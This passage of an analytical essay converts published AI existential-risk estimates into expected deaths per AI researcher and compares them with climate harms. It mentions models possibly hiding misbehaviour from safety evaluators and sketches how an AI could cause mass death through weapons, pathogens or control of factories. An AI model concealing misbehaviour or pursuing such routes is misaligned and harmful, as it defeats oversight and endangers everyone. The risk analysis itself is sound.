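Other surveys use outcomes that nobody can convert into deaths. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. They still put inequality and unemployment above 10% even if people took pragmatic steps to reduce the danger. But catastrophic unemployment would not necessarily kill most of the people it affects, so multiplying that 10% by eight billion would be a mistake.

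More discussion doesn't seem to bring people's estimates of AI risk closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who spent a long time looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, but one of the best they found would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point on average. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI does severe harm to humanity and the worried group 40%. A good part of the dispute is therefore about how soon the harm could come and how complete it could be.

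A reader who trusted experts completely would still have to choose between them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the reader relied on only one expert.

Language models give much more similar estimates than people do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. It would be rash to count these as 241 more independent opinions, because the models learned from much the same text, including years of people saying "10%". The similarity may only reflect what people usually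 write.

### Looking for a precedent

Comparisons with past events depend less on opinion. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff bases his range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 on such comparisons. If superhuman AI is like the arrival of a much cleverer species, the comparison is with the share of species that died out after such arrivals, which is as high as 67% depending on which animals he counts, with a weighted average of 6.7%. If it is like other threats that people have said could end humanity, such as asteroids and engineered plagues, the average is about 0.005%.

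A third comparison is with earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None of them wiped out humanity, so the count is zero, but few people would conclude that the risk is exactly zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical fix that amounts to adding one imaginary case to the record and counting it as half an extinction. After 81 threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate would be

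0.5 ÷ 82 ≈ 0.61%

which matches his lowest figure for this comparison. Adding two imaginary cases, one of them an extinction, would give 1 ÷ 83, or about 1.2%. Both are respectable choices, and the answer doubles because of a disaster that never took place. He says himself that these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption.

The exercise is still useful because it shows that a high estimate has to rely on a comparison with what humans did to mammoths, and a very low one on a comparison with asteroids. So the disagreement is partly about what AI is like, which people can at least argue about.

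*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* splits the path to catastrophe into six steps that must all happen, and uses a survey in which 42 people gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, but the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, and it finds that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. A low probability for any one step makes the overall risk low, so most combinations of plausible answers give a low risk and a few give a very high one.

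The essay concludes that averages mislead. They can mislead someone asking what kind of world we probably live in, but expected deaths are an average by definition. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The risk is probably 1%, but expected deaths are 5.9% of 8.2 billion. Similarly, if the uncertainties about the six steps are independent, the average of all the possible products is the product of the averages, which is 18.7% again. For a contributor, using that average gives about 15,300 expected deaths rather than about 1,300.

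Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is sceptical for more physical reasons. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes working with two colleagues to find out how AI could kill everyone. They concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if somebody could produce them in secret. Vermeer's team judged extinction very hard to achieve but not impossible.

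This argument is stronger against extinction than against a large number of deaths. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to rebuild the species. Counting those survivors only reduces the researcher's share from 8,200 deaths to 8,199. Vermeer also lists things an AI would need, including control of the weapons or factories and a way to keep going after society collapsed. If an AI is unlikely to get these, mass death on that scale is unlikely too, and her share should be lower.

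### Today's models and later ones

Most of the high estimates are about AI systems that don't exist yet. There is more evidence about current systems, and it is fairly reassuring. In an August 2026 risk report covering the models it had on 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, more than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

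The review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The report relies a good deal on the lack of any observed serious misbehaviour. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, that is evidence of safety only if the models are bad at hiding what they do.

If the risk is rated low because the models' abilities are limited, the capabilities researcher removes that protection by succeeding. There are signs that this could happen quickly. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, this time after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold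 for AI that speeds up AI research.

A researcher can't use either review to replace the 10% in her sum. Suppose, for illustration, that the current models have a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone. That is 82,000 expected deaths, or 0.8 for each of 100,000 contributors. The rest of her figure, thousands of deaths, comes from later systems and depends on how much of her work is still in use when they arrive. If her methods are obsolete by then, she may have contributed very little to the danger.

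### From 8 deaths to 41,000

With 100,000 contributors, each percentage point of risk adds 820 expected deaths to one person's share. The table treats every estimate as the chance that everyone dies, so its results are too high where the question also covered disempowerment.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Expected deaths per contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference classes, low end | 0.01% | 8 |
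| Sceptical forecasters, median | 0.12% | 98 |
| Six-step model, best estimate | 1.6% | 1,310 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 4,100 |
| Language models, median | 10% | 8,200 |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 13,300 |
| Worried forecasters, median | 20% | 16,400 |
| Harvard audience, mean | about 50% | 41,000 |

A range this wide may still be useful to someone deciding what to do, because even the low end is serious. Eight deaths is nearly fifty times the 0.17 for an average American's lifetime emissions. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* makes a similar point about its 1.6% figure, saying that a 1.6% chance of dying from the operation would be reason to think very hard before donating bone marrow to save a stranger.

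But the estimate could be lower than eight, because dividing the same 0.01% among 1.6 million contributors makes each one's share half a death. Bostrom's argument about the lives that AI might save is also strongest when the risk is low, so at this end of the table a researcher could claim that her work prevents more deaths than it causes.

Whether the range helps depends on the decision. If a researcher would leave her job if it caused more than one expected death, she doesn't need to know which estimate is right, because her share reaches one death when the risk is about 1 in 82,000 and every estimate in the table is higher than that. If she instead plans to stay and give $500,000 a year for ten years to the climate charities that Founders Pledge recommends, she would prevent about 68 deaths, at $73,000 per death averted. That equals her share if the risk is 0.08%, which lies between the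 reference-class minimum and the sceptics' median, so whether she would prevent more deaths than her share depends on which estimate is right.

The other answer is that such numbers do more harm than good. Vermeer's team doubted that forecasts of extinction help people make policy at all. A figure like 8,200 looks like a measurement, and someone who hears it may never learn that it began as a researcher's hunch about a round number. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also say that the focus on speculative disasters draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

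These are good objections to quoting 8,200 by itself. They are weaker against "820 deaths for each percentage point of risk", which leaves the reader to supply the probability. Refusing to give any number doesn't avoid the problem, because a researcher who stays in her job has in effect decided that the risk is low enough. The climate figures need the same treatment, though their range is smaller, and the difference between 0.17 and 0.14 deaths shouldn't matter to anyone.

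### Deaths together and deaths apart

Suppose the probabilities were equally good. The two sums would still describe very different things. Take 1,000 average Americans and assume that Bressler's newer estimate is correct. Together their lifetime emissions cause about 170 deaths, in different decades and mostly in different places. Luck largely evens out over so many separate events. (Errors in the model don't. If people turn out to be much more vulnerable to heat than Bressler assumes, the figure is too low for all 1,000 at once.)

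If 1,000 AI researchers each add a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, together they cause 8.2 million expected deaths. The actual number would be far from that average, with a 99.9% chance of no deaths and a 0.1% chance of 8.2 billion.

A single researcher's work will almost certainly change nothing but might kill everybody, and the average of 8,200 deaths does not show this. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, measures how widely the possible outcomes vary. For the researcher it is 8.2 million deaths, a thousand times her average. For the American driver it is about 0.4 of a death, if the deaths occur independently.

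AI could also kill people in smaller numbers. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Divided among 100,000 contributors, 50 deaths come to 0.0005 each, so events of that size hardly affect the sum directly. They may matter more as warnings, because some of the forecasters expect that a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died.

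The main argument for treating the two kinds of death alike is that the victims have no reason to prefer either. If a researcher adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person alive faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of her. If she instead did something certain to kill 8,200 people picked at random from the world's 8.2 billion, each person would face the same chance. It would be odd to tell someone that their risk of death counts for less, or for more, because everyone else would die with them.

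If we count only people now alive, it isn't obvious whether a death counts for more when everyone dies at once. Some people think it does, because nobody is left to bring up a child or finish a piece of work. But separate deaths leave widows and orphans to grieve, and extinction doesn't. The case for treating extinction as much worse usually rests on the generations who would never be born, and both sums leave them out.

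Another objection is that averages are a sensible guide to choices people face repeatedly. An insurer can rely on them because it has thousands of customers and can recover a bad year's losses through later premiums. Extinction leaves no later years in which to make up the loss. That seems to me a reason to be more careful with the gamble, but others take it as a reason to distrust the average, whether it is high or low, because the researcher will almost certainly never harm anyone in this way.

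The researcher's figure is sensitive to how we weigh large disasters. Suppose the badness of an event grows slightly faster than the number of deaths, as that number to the power 1.1. A one-in-a-million chance of 8.2 billion deaths is then as bad as about 80,000 separate deaths. With a power of 0.9, it is as bad as about 840. The driver's figure barely changes in either case, provided her victims die in separate small events. So a reader can accept every input to the researcher's sum and still think the result is about ten times as bad, or a tenth as bad, as the 8,200 expected deaths it gives. Stating the chance and the number of deaths separately, as one in a million and 8.2 billion, is more informative than giving only their product.
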